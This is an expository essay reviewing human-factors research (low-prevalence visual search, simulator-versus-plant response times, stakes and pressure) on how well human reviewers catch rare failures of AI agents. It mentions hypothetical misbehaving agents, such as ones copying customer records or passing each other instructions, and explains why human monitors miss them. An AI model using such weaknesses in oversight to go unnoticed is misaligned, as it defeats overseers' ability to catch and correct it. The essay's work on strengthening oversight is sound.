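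Planting errors also makes problems less rare. If 5 percent of the reviewer's alerts were planted errors that looked like real problems, she would catch about 32 percent of real problems, up from 0.7 percent, even if she adjusted her criterion only for rarity. Both benefits depend on her being unable to recognise a planted error without checking. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, but they assumed the same formula for effort, so their experiments cannot show that planted alerts keep real people watchful.

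An employer could instead pay a fixed salary and make checking a duty. This works to the extent that the employer can observe the checking. Software can record that a reviewer kept a log open for two minutes, but not whether she read it. Requiring her to write a reason for each alert she dismisses gives better evidence of effort, though after several hundred harmless alerts she may paste in the same sentence every time.

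Many people check carefully because they care about the work, not only because they are paid. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, warns that such professional norms cannot sustain attention by themselves when AI rarely fails. The models described here cannot establish this claim, because they leave out any motive except pay and effort. But the same calculation applies to a reviewer who wants to prevent harm as to one who wants a bonus. If preventing a failure is worth *V* to her, she checks when *pV* is at least *e*, so as failures become rarer, she has to care more about each one to keep checking. A norm about the act of checking, such as a rule among colleagues that nobody dismisses an alert without reading the log, does not weaken as failures become rarer.

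The employer can also ask for fewer checks. Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. If one case in a thousand is a failure, and nearly all failures fall within a recognisable tenth of the cases, the failure rate in that tenth is about one in a hundred. The bonus needed for a $1 check there falls from $1,000 to about $100. The best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found similarly automated the cases in which the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. This division is risky when an overseer's main job is to catch rare disasters, because nobody would read the log of an agent that was confidently deleting the wrong files.

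## Does practice with frequent alerts carry over to rare ones?

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for targets in images that resembled X-rayed baggage, and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when one in a hundred did, according to Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013) in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*. They raised almost no false alarms. Someone who catches 93 percent of targets in training where half the images contain one may therefore catch 70 percent when targets are rare, even if they have forgotten nothing.

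*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1 to 30 percent of displays contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell whether a target was present) did not reliably change. The shift in criterion was not reliably smaller among professionals, such as radiologists and security officers, than among novices.

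The true average is probably smaller, because small studies reported the most extreme shifts, which may mean that weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Still, the range they predict for future studies contains only shifts towards a stricter criterion. Such a shift does harm when missing something, such as a bomb in a suitcase, is far worse than a false alarm.

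In most of the rare-target conditions, 2 to 5 percent of displays had targets. Very few conditions went below 1 percent, as real jobs often do. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and the hypothetical reviewer's real problems are rarer still. The shift grew with the gap in prevalence between the two conditions, so the reviewer's shift might be larger than average, but results from 2 to 5 percent are weak evidence of what happens at 0.1 percent.

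### Why people miss rare targets

A stricter criterion describes the pattern of errors but doesn't explain what people do differently while they search. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff tested the fairly reassuring possibility that, after hundreds of empty displays, people press "absent" out of habit and realise a moment later that they had seen the target.

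Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of other things, such as toys and fruit. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. People without that key missed 10 percent of tools when half the displays contained one, 19 percent when one in 10 did and 31 percent when one in 50 did. People with the key missed 4, 10 and 10 percent. Before their corrections, they had missed 27 percent when one in 50 displays contained a tool, so they had seen many of the tools they first reported absent.

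This was a small experiment, with ten people in each group. Peltier and Becker (2017) report in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* that neither they nor another team could replicate the result. Mitroff himself later published a paper that found the low-prevalence effect. A button that recalls a dismissed alert would cost an employer little and let people correct some slips, but it probably would not remove the effect.

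People may also stop searching too soon. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, answers leading up to a miss were about a quarter of a second faster than answers leading up to a hit. In eye-tracking studies, people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer (Donnelly and colleagues, 2019, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). Peltier and Becker had 141 students search for a letter T among 24 similar shapes, and those who spent longer on displays without a T were much more accurate at finding rare targets (a correlation of 0.79).

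Attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect by slowing people down have mostly failed, which suggests that hasty searching is not the whole problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of these attempts in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. Showing them, as they searched, which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their search more thorough. The students who searched for longer may have been more careful in other ways too, so their results do not show that extra time by itself would help.

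People can also look directly at a rare target and fail to recognise it, as Collins and Schmidt note, citing a 2015 study by Hout and colleagues. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, cite eye-movement research which found that people were less likely to look at a rare target, and less likely to identify it once they had looked. If the same applies to logs, a rule that the reviewer must open every log would help only with the first problem. She could still look at the command that copied the customer records and see nothing odd in it.

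These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably depends on the pace of the work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under three seconds on average. They point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, and that a large 2003 radiology study found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Becker and colleagues note that later research did find the effect in trained radiologists. A reviewer with forty alerts a day works at roughly a radiologist's pace, so habitual keypresses are unlikely to cause many of her misses, though a strict criterion and failures of recognition still could.

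### What people believe about the rate

People can adjust to a low base rate only if they have some way to learn that it is low. In laboratory studies, they often learn this from feedback after every answer on whether it was correct. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger in studies with such feedback than in studies without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 1.9.

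In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) compared the two situations more directly. People looked for a T among Ls when 80 percent of displays contained one and again when 20 percent did. The 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of targets and gave up sooner when targets were less common. For the 98 people who received no feedback, the miss rate did not reliably change, but they made more false alarms when targets were less common.

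Cox suggests that people who find few targets and get no feedback may suspect they are missing some, and so accept weaker evidence. Feedback lets people see that there was nothing to find. False feedback can exploit this suspicion. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which Schwark and colleagues told participants, after 20 percent of their correct "absent" answers, that they had missed a target. The participants then caught more real targets but also made more false alarms.

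Even without feedback, people can learn how often targets appear. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but showed an on-screen message saying whether targets would be common or rare in the next set of trials, and people still missed 31 percent of the rarest targets. Knowing that targets are rare may be enough to make people miss more of them.

Caruso and colleagues conclude that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. That is somewhat reassuring for the reviewer, but her situation matches neither of Cox's experiments because she hears about her false alarms but may never hear about her misses. She could well become stricter than Cox's participants did.

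### Training at one rate and testing at another

Most of these experiments show how people behave at a given rate, not what they carry over from training at a different one. Madhavan and colleagues ran three studies of this carry-over. Students looked for dangerous objects, either pieces of sharp glass or metal tools, in X-ray images of cluttered bags, each shown for four seconds. They clicked on a dangerous object if they saw one, did nothing if they didn't, and then received feedback.

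Three groups trained on images of bags. Weapons appeared in 100 percent of the bags for one group, 50 percent for another and 20 percent for the third. All three groups then took a test of 100 bags, 20 of which contained a weapon. Nobody told them the rates.

In the first study, 36 students trained on 400 bags and were tested on the same weapons. During training, the students who saw a weapon in every bag had the highest hit rate, at 80 percent, compared with 57 percent for those who saw one in 20 percent of bags. In the test, the two groups had nearly equal hit rates, at 71 and 72 percent respectively. The group that had trained with weapons in 50 percent of bags did slightly better, at 78 percent, but the groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or criterion.

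The second study, with 33 students, used the same training but put new weapons of the same two kinds in the test. The third, with 34, also used new weapons in the test but gave every group 100 weapons to find in training, so the groups had to search 100, 200 and 500 bags.

| Share of training bags with a weapon | Same weapons in the test (hits / false alarms) | New weapons (hits / false alarms) | New weapons, equal number seen in training (hits / false alarms) |
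|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71% / 8% | 72% / 42% | 69% / 33% |
| 50% | 78% / 4% | 56% / 19% | 59% / 20% |
| 20% | 72% / 2% | 48% / 17% | 61% / 16% |

(For the second study's 20 percent group, the paper gives a false-alarm rate of 17 percent in the text and 2 percent in a table. The reported sensitivity and significance test fit the higher figure.)

In the second study's test of 100 bags, students who had trained only on bags with weapons found about 14 of the 20 new weapons, while those who had trained with weapons in 20 percent of bags found about 10. But the weapons-only group also flagged about 34 of the 80 harmless bags, compared with 13. The groups' sensitivity did not differ significantly. The weapons-only students had mainly learned to say "weapon" more often, so their hits alone would overstate the benefit of their training. They also took longer to find the weapons they found, averaging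 2.6 seconds compared with 2.1.

When every group had seen the same number of weapons, the differences in hits were no longer significant, although the group that trained only on weapons still made twice as many false alarms as the group that trained at 20 percent. Madhavan and colleagues conclude that how many targets people see in training matters more than how common those targets are. The third study doesn't quite isolate the effect of number, because the 20 percent group practised on five times as many bags as the 100 percent group. With only 11 or 12 students in most groups, a useful difference in sensitivity could easily have gone undetected.

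The reviewer's course had real problems in half its alerts, so the relevant comparison is between the 50 and 20 percent groups. These groups did not differ significantly in criterion or false alarms in either study with new weapons. A course with many real problems therefore need not make people too quick to report a problem, provided that it also contains plenty of harmless cases.

The studies provide much less evidence about what happens when problems are truly rare. A weapon in 20 percent of bags is 200 times as common as a weapon in one bag per thousand. The test also came straight after training and lasted only 100 bags, so the students had little time to get used to finding nothing. Nobody measured what they retained a month later.

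Practice scores partly predict performance when targets are less frequent. Peltier and Becker tested the same 141 students with targets in 50 percent of displays and with targets in 10 percent. They scored each student by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. The average score fell from 0.56 to 0.40 at the lower rate, but the two sets of scores correlated at 0.67, so students who did well with frequent targets tended to do well with less frequent ones. A course score could therefore help an employer choose between candidates, but the employer could still be badly wrong about how many real problems the chosen candidate will miss.

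### Bursts of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues published seven experiments on ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Peltier and Becker list the attempts, which included making people answer more slowly, having them search in pairs and adding a second, more common kind of target. Detection of rare targets improved only when people occasionally did a short burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback after each answer, then returned to rare targets without feedback. They also made more false alarms afterwards, which suggests that the burst made their criterion more lenient without improving their sensitivity.

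Wolfe's group later studied 125 newly trained airport screeners, the people in this research who most resemble a reviewer just out of training. Becker and colleagues cite the study as evidence that professional screeners also show the low-prevalence effect, so training had not eliminated it. A burst of frequent targets again made the screeners' criterion more lenient, and Caruso and colleagues report that the change persisted when targets became rare again. However, the screeners searched simulated bags in a single test, so the study doesn't show whether a burst would still help several days later.

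To examine what people learn from a burst of practice, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 percent of the displays, and students got no feedback on their answers. Halfway through, some students got a burst of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T. Others got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. Students got feedback after every extra display. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary displays by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below about 2 percent.

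The next experiment is less encouraging for training. Students now looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how often each appeared in the extra displays. The more often a letter appeared there, the more students improved at detecting it in the ordinary displays. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students did not improve at all at detecting the other.

Eye tracking showed that the extra displays had this effect by changing the order in which students looked at the shapes. With 24 shapes on the screen, students looked at about 16 or 17 before deciding that there was no target, with or without extra displays. When most of the extra displays contained an O, students looked first at shapes that resembled an O. They were less likely to overlook a target altogether, but no better at recognising one once they had looked at it.

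This is a serious limit for a person overseeing AI agents. A weekly burst of stolen-password alerts might keep the reviewer quick to spot stolen passwords without helping them notice two agents that have begun to pass each other instructions. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples could prime a broader category, such as weapons in general. In Wolfe's 2007 experiment, the guns and knives in the bursts differed from the ones people later had to find, so some generalisation within a category is possible.

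A final experiment, with 81 students, removed the feedback for about half of them. The extra displays helped even without feedback, and the hit rate across both groups rose from 69 to 74 percent. Becker and colleagues infer that extra targets work mainly by making people believe that targets are more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because the group that received it was more accurate overall. But that comparison includes the block of trials in which neither group received feedback, so some of the difference may be due to chance differences between the students in each group.

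The extra displays also raised the actual rate of targets. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 extra targets among 250 ordinary displays, so a quarter of the displays students saw had targets. To match that proportion in the reviewer's queue of forty mostly harmless alerts, an employer would have to add about 13 artificial ones a day.

### Changing the question

People can also avoid the low-prevalence effect by picking the item that most resembles the target, instead of answering yes or no. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, Taylor and colleagues tested this "similarity search" in three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. People picked an item in every display, whether or not a target was present. The researchers found strong low-prevalence effects under ordinary instructions but could not detect the effect with similarity search,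 which needed no training.

Becker and colleagues point out that people using this method pick something in every display, so at an airport they would flag an item in every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva tried to avoid this by having people first pick the item most similar to a target and then decide whether it was one, but the low-prevalence effect returned in the second decision.

The method could still help the reviewer decide where to look. At the end of each morning, she might choose the three most suspicious alerts and read their logs closely, even if none seemed alarming. But she would then have to decide whether anything was wrong, and she would expect the answer to be no, just as before.

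### Learning what harmless cases look like

Harmless cases are more plentiful than the failures an overseer has to catch. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues therefore tried training people to recognise the ordinary contents of luggage, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out. Sixty novices sorted 196 X-ray images of single objects into categories. One group sorted only dangerous objects, another only safe ones, and a third group sorted half of each. They all then judged 168 packed bags, half of which contained a dangerous object that nobody had seen in training.

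The group that had studied only dangerous objects caught 74 percent of them but raised false alarms on 38 percent of harmless bags. The group that had studied only safe objects had fewer false alarms, at 15 percent, but also fewer hits, at 62 percent. The mixed group came close to the better of these results on each measure, with 70 percent hits and 19 percent false alarms. Sensitivity was about 1.45 in both groups that had studied safe objects and 1.0 in the group that had not.

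Each group leaned towards the answer it had practised. People who had seen only dangerous objects tended to call bags dangerous, much like Madhavan's students who had never seen a harmless bag. They did this even though the researchers had told them to treat unfamiliar objects as safe.

In a later experiment, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues tested a longer course, which added groups of three safe objects and practice bags with feedback. They compared it with the same amount of time spent on practice bags alone. The 16 people who took the course had a higher hit rate than the practice-only group and about the same false alarm rate. The gain in sensitivity was not quite statistically significant, and bags with overlapping objects remained hard for both groups.

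Overall, half the bags in these tests were dangerous, so the tests do not show that learning about harmless objects protects people against the low-prevalence effect. A group that leans towards "safe" at that rate might lean much further when almost no bags are dangerous. But the approach suits AI oversight in one respect, because a company has a vast number of logs from agents that did nothing wrong. The company would have to keep the training up to date, since each new model's ordinary behavior may differ, and reviewers would still miss an agent that fails while doing ordinary-looking things.

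### Answering alarms that are usually false

In all these experiments, people had to find the target themselves, but much of the reviewer's work is answering alerts that a monitor has raised. James Bliss and colleagues found that people tend to answer alarms about as often as the alarms prove true, which psychologists call probability matching. If a quarter of alarms are true, people tend to answer roughly a quarter of them.

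Half the alerts on the reviewer's course are real, so matching would lead her to act on half of them. That is also the best policy if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. At work, ten of the 10,000 alerts each year are real, so matching would lead her to act on ten a year. If she chose those ten at random, she would catch one real problem per century on average. If she chose the ten with the strongest evidence, and her sensitivity were 2, she would catch about 13 percent of real problems, or about four every three years.

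A person who acts on as many alerts as there are real problems makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms, because for every real problem she misses, she stops one harmless job. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that the low-prevalence effect probably occurs because people try to balance the two mistakes in this way. When half the cases are real, this strategy produces a neutral criterion. When one in a thousand is real, the reviewer would have about nine misses and nine false alarms a year. She would be missing nearly nine in ten real problems and stopping fewer than one in a thousand harmless jobs, though the equal counts might look fair to her.

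It is uncertain whether people would match this closely when only one alert in a thousand is real. The reviewer might stop answering or, if she understood the stakes, answer far more often. If she did match, a better monitor could help her without further training. Suppose it removed nine-tenths of the harmless alerts and none of the real ones, and the remaining alerts were no harder to judge. About one alert in a hundred would be real, and she would catch about 32 percent of real problems instead of 13 percent.

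## Do people respond differently when the consequences are real?

A student who misses a gun in a search experiment harms nobody. Low stakes like these can distort practice in two opposite ways. The hypothetical reviewer may be careless on her course because no real data is at risk, in which case her score will understate how well she does at work. She may also be unusually alert, because her trainers are watching her and she knows that something will go wrong that morning, and then her score will overstate how well she does at work.

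Both can happen in the same session. She might open each practice alert at once because she is waiting for it, then decide without much thought because a wrong decision has no consequences. Her quick responses could raise her overall score about as much as her careless decisions lower it, so a score that matched her results at work would not prove that the practice was realistic.

### Biases in simulators

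In *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, Shirley and Smidts list simulator biases identified from research on flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators. Some are environmental, caused by physical differences between the simulator and the workplace. Their own simulator showed a reactor's control panels on screens, and students had trouble with switches that would have been easier to work by hand. The other biases are motivational and arise because people know the exercise is artificial.

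Shirley and Smidts call it cavalier behaviour when people are careless because nothing real can go wrong. Its opposite, hypervigilance, is extra care from people who know someone is observing them or who expect trouble. Trainers can offer a reward to discourage carelessness, but the reward may make people more alert than they would be at work. Shirley and Smidts suggest rewarding earnest effort instead of a perfect result.

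People in a simulator may also follow the rules because an evaluator is present. An operator who sometimes skips a step at the plant is likely to follow every step in front of a regulator, just as the reviewer may read every log in full during her course and skim them a month later. People may also expect a particular accident in the simulator. They respond faster than they would at work if they guess correctly, but may ignore signs of what is actually happening if they guess wrong.

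Shirley and Smidts cite a study of simulated anaesthesia in which the practitioner anticipated that something would go wrong in at least 64 percent of scenarios. Researchers saw too much attention to the monitors in nearly 70 percent, and a recording camera was a significant distraction in 26 percent. Shirley and Smidts give no matching figures for real operations. A careful anaesthetist may anticipate trouble there too, so the simulator could have added much less than 64 percentage points.

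In that study, asking the anaesthetist to supervise a junior colleague reduced the excess alertness. Shirley and Smidts suggest reducing it in reactor operators by giving them a routine maintenance job and running some sessions in which nothing goes wrong. An employer could similarly slip a practice alert into an afternoon of the reviewer's ordinary work. But these measures only reduce excess alertness, and a mistake in practice would still have no real consequences for her.

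### A graded exam for student operators

Shirley and Smidts also tried to measure the effect of raising the stakes. In 2014 and 2015, thirty students on a nuclear power course at Ohio State University worked in pairs in a reactor simulator, responding to accidents that included a reactor coolant leak and a ruptured steam generator tube. One student read out the procedures and directed the response, while the other read the instruments and worked the controls. In 2015, each pair did two ungraded practice sessions and then two sessions that counted towards their final exam.

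The researchers measured how long each pair took to shut down the reactor and then to move from the general emergency procedure to one for a specific accident. After each session, the students rated how real the simulator had felt, on a scale from feeling like a college student in a simulator to an operator in a power plant. The analysis used 41 sessions.

Shirley and Smidts estimated the effect of the exam in two steps. Graded sessions felt more real, by about 1.1 levels on a five-level scale, and each additional level of realism was associated with a shutdown about 7 percent faster than average. Multiplying the two gives an estimated shutdown about 8 percent faster in the exam, which is roughly 42 seconds less than the 530-second average.

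The estimate is weak evidence that stakes matter. It misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.08), and the researchers had simplified the model by repeatedly removing weak links, which tends to exaggerate those that remain. In 2015 the exam always came after the practice sessions, and half the pairs met the same two types of accident again, so they may have been faster simply because they had done it before. Eight pairs supplied 32 of the 41 sessions, so the sessions were not independent.

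Shirley and Smidts call the work a demonstration of a method and do not expect the numbers to hold for experienced operators. They recommend about 200 sessions for firmer conclusions. They also did not try to distinguish responsible behaviour from hypervigilance. A graded exam raises the stakes, but students also know that someone is watching and that an accident is coming.

Training had a much larger estimated effect than grading. The 2015 students, who had a fuller course and more time in the simulator, shut down the reactor sooner than the 2014 students. The gap was about 55 percent of the average shutdown time. The two years also differed in other ways, so training may not explain the whole difference.

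The results on expectations matter more for AI oversight, though they are no more certain. Students who had strongly expected a different accident tended to shut down the reactor sooner but took longer to settle on a diagnosis. Shirley and Smidts explain that shutting down is the right response to any severe accident, so expecting any accident helps, while diagnosis requires identifying the correct one. If the reviewer can pause any agent safely, expecting trouble will help her act in time, even if she is wrong about what kind. If she has to decide which of five running agents has caused the damage, a wrong expectation could use up the minutes she needs.

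To illustrate a use of their model, Shirley and Smidts predicted response times in a real control room. They assumed that operators there would feel the situation was real, have no false expectations and worry as much as the most worried students. The model predicted that real operators would shut down the reactor about 7 percent faster than in the simulator and diagnose the accident about 13 percent faster. But Shirley and Smidts write that operators are generally expected to take longer in a real control room. Their calculation accounts for realism and worry but not for the surprise of an accident at a real plant.

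### Nuclear operators in simulators and at their plants

In the early 1980s, researchers compared how quickly operators responded to trouble in simulators and at working nuclear plants. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people respond to real events as they do to practice ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to know which safety actions it could leave to operators and which should be automatic. Few records showed how long operators took in real emergencies, so the researchers planned to rely on simulators and use plant records to correct the results.

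*Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) presented a preliminary comparison. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* followed in 1983. Both measured how long after an abnormal event operators took their first correct manual action.

The simulator data for boiling water reactors, one of the two main American designs, came from ten exercises. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that 24 groups of operators from three utilities took part while a computer recorded their responses. The operators did not know which events they would face, and the researchers told them to respond as they would at their plant (Krois and Haas, 1985, *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*).

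For the plant data, researchers searched for similar events in the incident reports that plants file with the regulator. They then visited the plants and reconstructed what had happened from the records.

Beare and colleagues found that experienced operators generally responded faster in the simulator than in real events, and their times varied less. Krois and Haas reported that experienced operators of boiling water reactors took six to seven times as long in real events. If the reviewer took one minute to save the backups in practice and slowed down that much in a real failure, she would need six to seven minutes, which would be too late if she had only four.

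The gap may be smaller for other operators. Among relatively inexperienced operators of pressurised water reactors, the other main design, simulator times first appeared to be as long as plant times or longer. The times were more comparable when researchers looked at records from the plant that the simulator was built to copy. This was one of the fairer comparisons, and it found no sixfold difference. But because it involved less experienced operators, it doesn't rule out a real gap among experienced ones.

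### How much of the gap comes from the records?

A simulator's computer recorded actions precisely, whereas plant staff often logged times by hand. Krois and Haas report that staff typically rounded to the nearest minute and often made the entry some time after the event. If an alarm sounded at 10:03:20 and an operator acted at 10:04:40, the log would show 10:03 and 10:05, so an 80-second response would be recorded as two minutes. If both events had happened 20 seconds later, the log would show 10:04 and 10:05, and the same response would be recorded as one minute.

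Rounding therefore makes plant times look more variable, lengthening some and shortening others by no more than a minute. That could distort comparisons of responses that take only a few seconds, but it could not make a typical two-minute response look like a twelve-minute one. Operators could misremember times by more than a minute, and it isn't obvious whether they would overestimate or underestimate them.

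The choice of events could also widen the gap. Plants report events that meet the regulator's criteria, so a fault that an operator fixed within seconds may never have been reported. If so, the plant records would overrepresent slow responses. Krois and Haas also mention misleading report titles, missing times and differences in the records each plant kept. They call the findings suggestive but not conclusive.

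Beare and colleagues compared faults that appear suddenly with faults that develop slowly. At the plants, typical response times were much longer and much more variable for slow faults than for sudden ones. This difference did not appear in the simulator. One plausible explanation is that crews in a simulator expect trouble, so they watch the instruments more closely than crews on an ordinary shift and notice a slow drift earlier. Krois and Haas similarly suggest that operators in training reasonably expect emergencies and so detect the symptoms sooner.

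Operators could also appear slower in real events than in simulators because of how their response times are measured. In a simulator, researchers know exactly when a fault begins and when its first sign appears. After a slow leak at a plant, investigators have to judge when the first sign was visible. If hindsight leads them to choose too early a moment, the operators will look slower than they were.

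Real events also happen in more varied conditions. A real alarm may go off during a shift change or while half the panel is out for repair. Beare and colleagues thought this variation was responsible for the extreme range of response times at the plant. Across all the events, the slowest 5 percent of responses took at least five times as long as the median, on average. Similarly, the reviewer might get her one real alert of the year while a colleague is on holiday and the logging software is down, and her employer could predict little about her response from an average of practice sessions.

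Even if the whole gap were real, it would not prove that operators perform worse when the stakes are high. They may act more slowly at a plant because an unnecessary shutdown is expensive and they want to be sure. The comparison also covers only speed, not mistakes. In the programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for deciding which tasks to give to operators. They wrote that too little time may make failure certain, but that operators can still fail when they have enough.

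The simulators also could not test whether the shock of a real emergency slows operators down. A draft industry standard assumed that operators would need extra time to recover from the shock of a rare, severe accident. Krois and Haas report that reaction times in the simulators did not seem to depend on how severe the accident was. But a severe simulated accident is no more dangerous than a mild one, so the result doesn't show that operators would be equally calm at a real plant.

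Some operators have said that they behave differently in practice than when the consequences are real. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) used such judgements and simulator timings to criticise a model that predicts operators' response times. These opinions are useful evidence that the two settings feel different, but people do not always judge their own speed well.

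### Paying people to find rare targets

Real plant emergencies are unexpected and dangerous, so researchers cannot use plant records to separate the effect of stakes from the effect of surprise. In a laboratory, they can change the stakes and keep everything else the same.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) tested whether rewards make people better at finding rare targets. Each of its four experiments had 36 participants, recruited online. They memorised three possible targets and looked for them under a time limit. Each display contained at most one target, and some targets appeared more often than others. In the experiments with rewards, participants earned points towards entries in a £25 lottery.

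When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. But the extra points reduced, and did not eliminate, the low-prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. With the rewards used, a target's frequency influenced people more than its point value.

Earlier studies had mixed results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe work by Navalpakkam and others in which a larger reward restored people's detection of rare targets, but two other teams found otherwise. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people collected many items from each display with no time limit, and favoured the most valuable items however rare they were. Time pressure could explain part of the difference, because people with plenty of time can look again for something valuable, while those in a hurry may look first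 for what they usually find.

These rewards resemble the stakes in signal detection theory, where a more valuable hit justifies acting on weaker evidence. The experiments suggest that people adjust in this direction, but not always enough. Raising the bonus for a stolen-data alert might make the reviewer look harder for stolen data, but her response to a chance at £25 would be weak evidence of how she would respond to the possible loss of a company's records. The study also varied how common each target was relative to the others, which differs from a job where nearly every case contains no target.

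### Risk and reliance on automation

A monetary bonus is different from the fear of causing an accident. In "The Effect of Risk on Trust Attitude and Trust Behavior in Interaction with Information and Decision Automation" (2023), Hoesterey and Onnasch used virtual reality to make mistakes feel dangerous. Participants diagnosed faults with help from an automated system while they appeared to be either near the ground or high above it, where a mistake could make them fall virtually.

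Some participants used a system that only organised information, and others used one that recommended a diagnosis. Those who received recommendations checked less, and their checking declined as the system kept being right. This decline was much weaker when participants worked at a height, but their stated trust in the system did not depend on the risk.

This suggests that carelessness in a low-stakes study may not carry over in full to a dangerous job. It also fits the suspicion that Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, might have been more careful with their own files. Only people's behaviour differed, so asking them how much they trusted the system would not have revealed the change.

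A virtual fall is immediate, and it happens to the person who made the mistake. If the reviewer misses a copied customer file, nothing may happen for weeks, and the harm will mostly affect strangers. Unlike someone standing above a virtual drop, she also sees no reminder of the danger each time she opens a log. So the experiment supports the claim that vivid danger can sustain checking, but it is weaker evidence for dangers people know about only in the abstract.

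### When pressure makes people worse

People can do worse at a task when they care more about doing it well. Roy Baumeister's "Choking Under Pressure" (1984) defines pressure as anything that makes it more important to perform well on a particular occasion. In his experiments, people did worse on tasks that required skill when they were competing, offered a cash reward or watched by an audience. He argued that pressure makes people monitor and consciously control movements they normally make without thinking, and that this impairs their performance.

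Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this account in "On the Fragility of Skilled Performance" (2001). They taught people to putt a golf ball under different conditions and then tested them under pressure. People who had practised normally, or while doing a distracting second task, putted worse under pressure, but people who had practised in front of a video camera did not. Being watched had apparently accustomed them to thinking about their own performance.

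Filming a practice session makes it less like ordinary work, but might also make it better preparation for a crisis. Trainers therefore have to decide what a session is for. They should observe the reviewer as unobtrusively as they can if they want to predict how she behaves on a quiet day, but they may want to watch her openly if the aim is for her to stay composed when her manager is standing behind her. Stress exposure training extends this idea by having trainees practise under deliberately stressful conditions.

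Unlike putting, reading logs requires a reviewer to hold several facts in mind and reason about them, such as which agent had access to a file and when another agent changed its permissions. Beilock and Carr's "When High-Powered People Fail" (2005) tested people on demanding mental arithmetic. Pressure worsened the performance of people with a large working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, but not of those with a smaller one. Worry probably took up some of the capacity that usually gave the stronger group its advantage.

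If these results from students solving arithmetic problems for modest rewards carry over to oversight, the reviewers with the best practice scores could have the largest drop in performance on the most complicated cases in a real emergency. An employer could reduce the demand on their memory by putting the relevant facts on one screen and allowing a simple first action, such as pausing the agent. But the results may not carry over, because experienced overseers may have well-practised routines that demand less working memory.

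### Stress in simulated and real medical emergencies

Some doctors handle both simulated and real emergencies within a few weeks, so researchers can compare how they respond under pressure in each. "Stress Levels During Emergency Care" (Dias and Scalabrini-Neto, 2016) measured medical residents' heart rate, blood pressure, saliva chemicals and reported anxiety in 16 real emergencies and 16 simulated ones.

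All the physical measures rose in the real emergencies, while only some rose significantly in the simulations. The size of the stress response did not differ significantly between the two, but with 16 emergencies of each kind, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It therefore shows that simulations can be stressful, but not that they are as stressful as real emergencies.

In "Simulation Fails to Replicate Stress in Trainees Performing a Technical Procedure in the Clinical Environment" (2017), Baker, Bhalla and colleagues studied eight trainee anaesthetists who put patients to sleep for emergency surgery and then repeated the procedure in a simulator. The trainees' average stress, measured from variations in the time between heartbeats, did not differ significantly between the two settings, but it changed differently over the steps of the procedure. A simulation could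 therefore match the average stress of the real procedure without reproducing when that stress occurs.

Neither study shows whether doctors made better decisions in one setting than in the other. People can make good or bad decisions with a racing heart, and trainees may be nervous in a simulator because a senior doctor is judging them. A stressful AI exercise could have the same weakness. If the reviewer's pulse rises because she fears embarrassment, that doesn't show she would cope with knowing that her decision might cut a hospital off from its records.

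### Stakes that no experiment can reproduce

Money, grades and a convincing virtual drop are small stakes compared with a catastrophe. Experiments that use them may show the direction in which a small increase in stakes changes behavior, but they cannot show whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses when the possible loss is a thousand times greater. For example, someone who checks more carefully to avoid a virtual fall might freeze in a real disaster.

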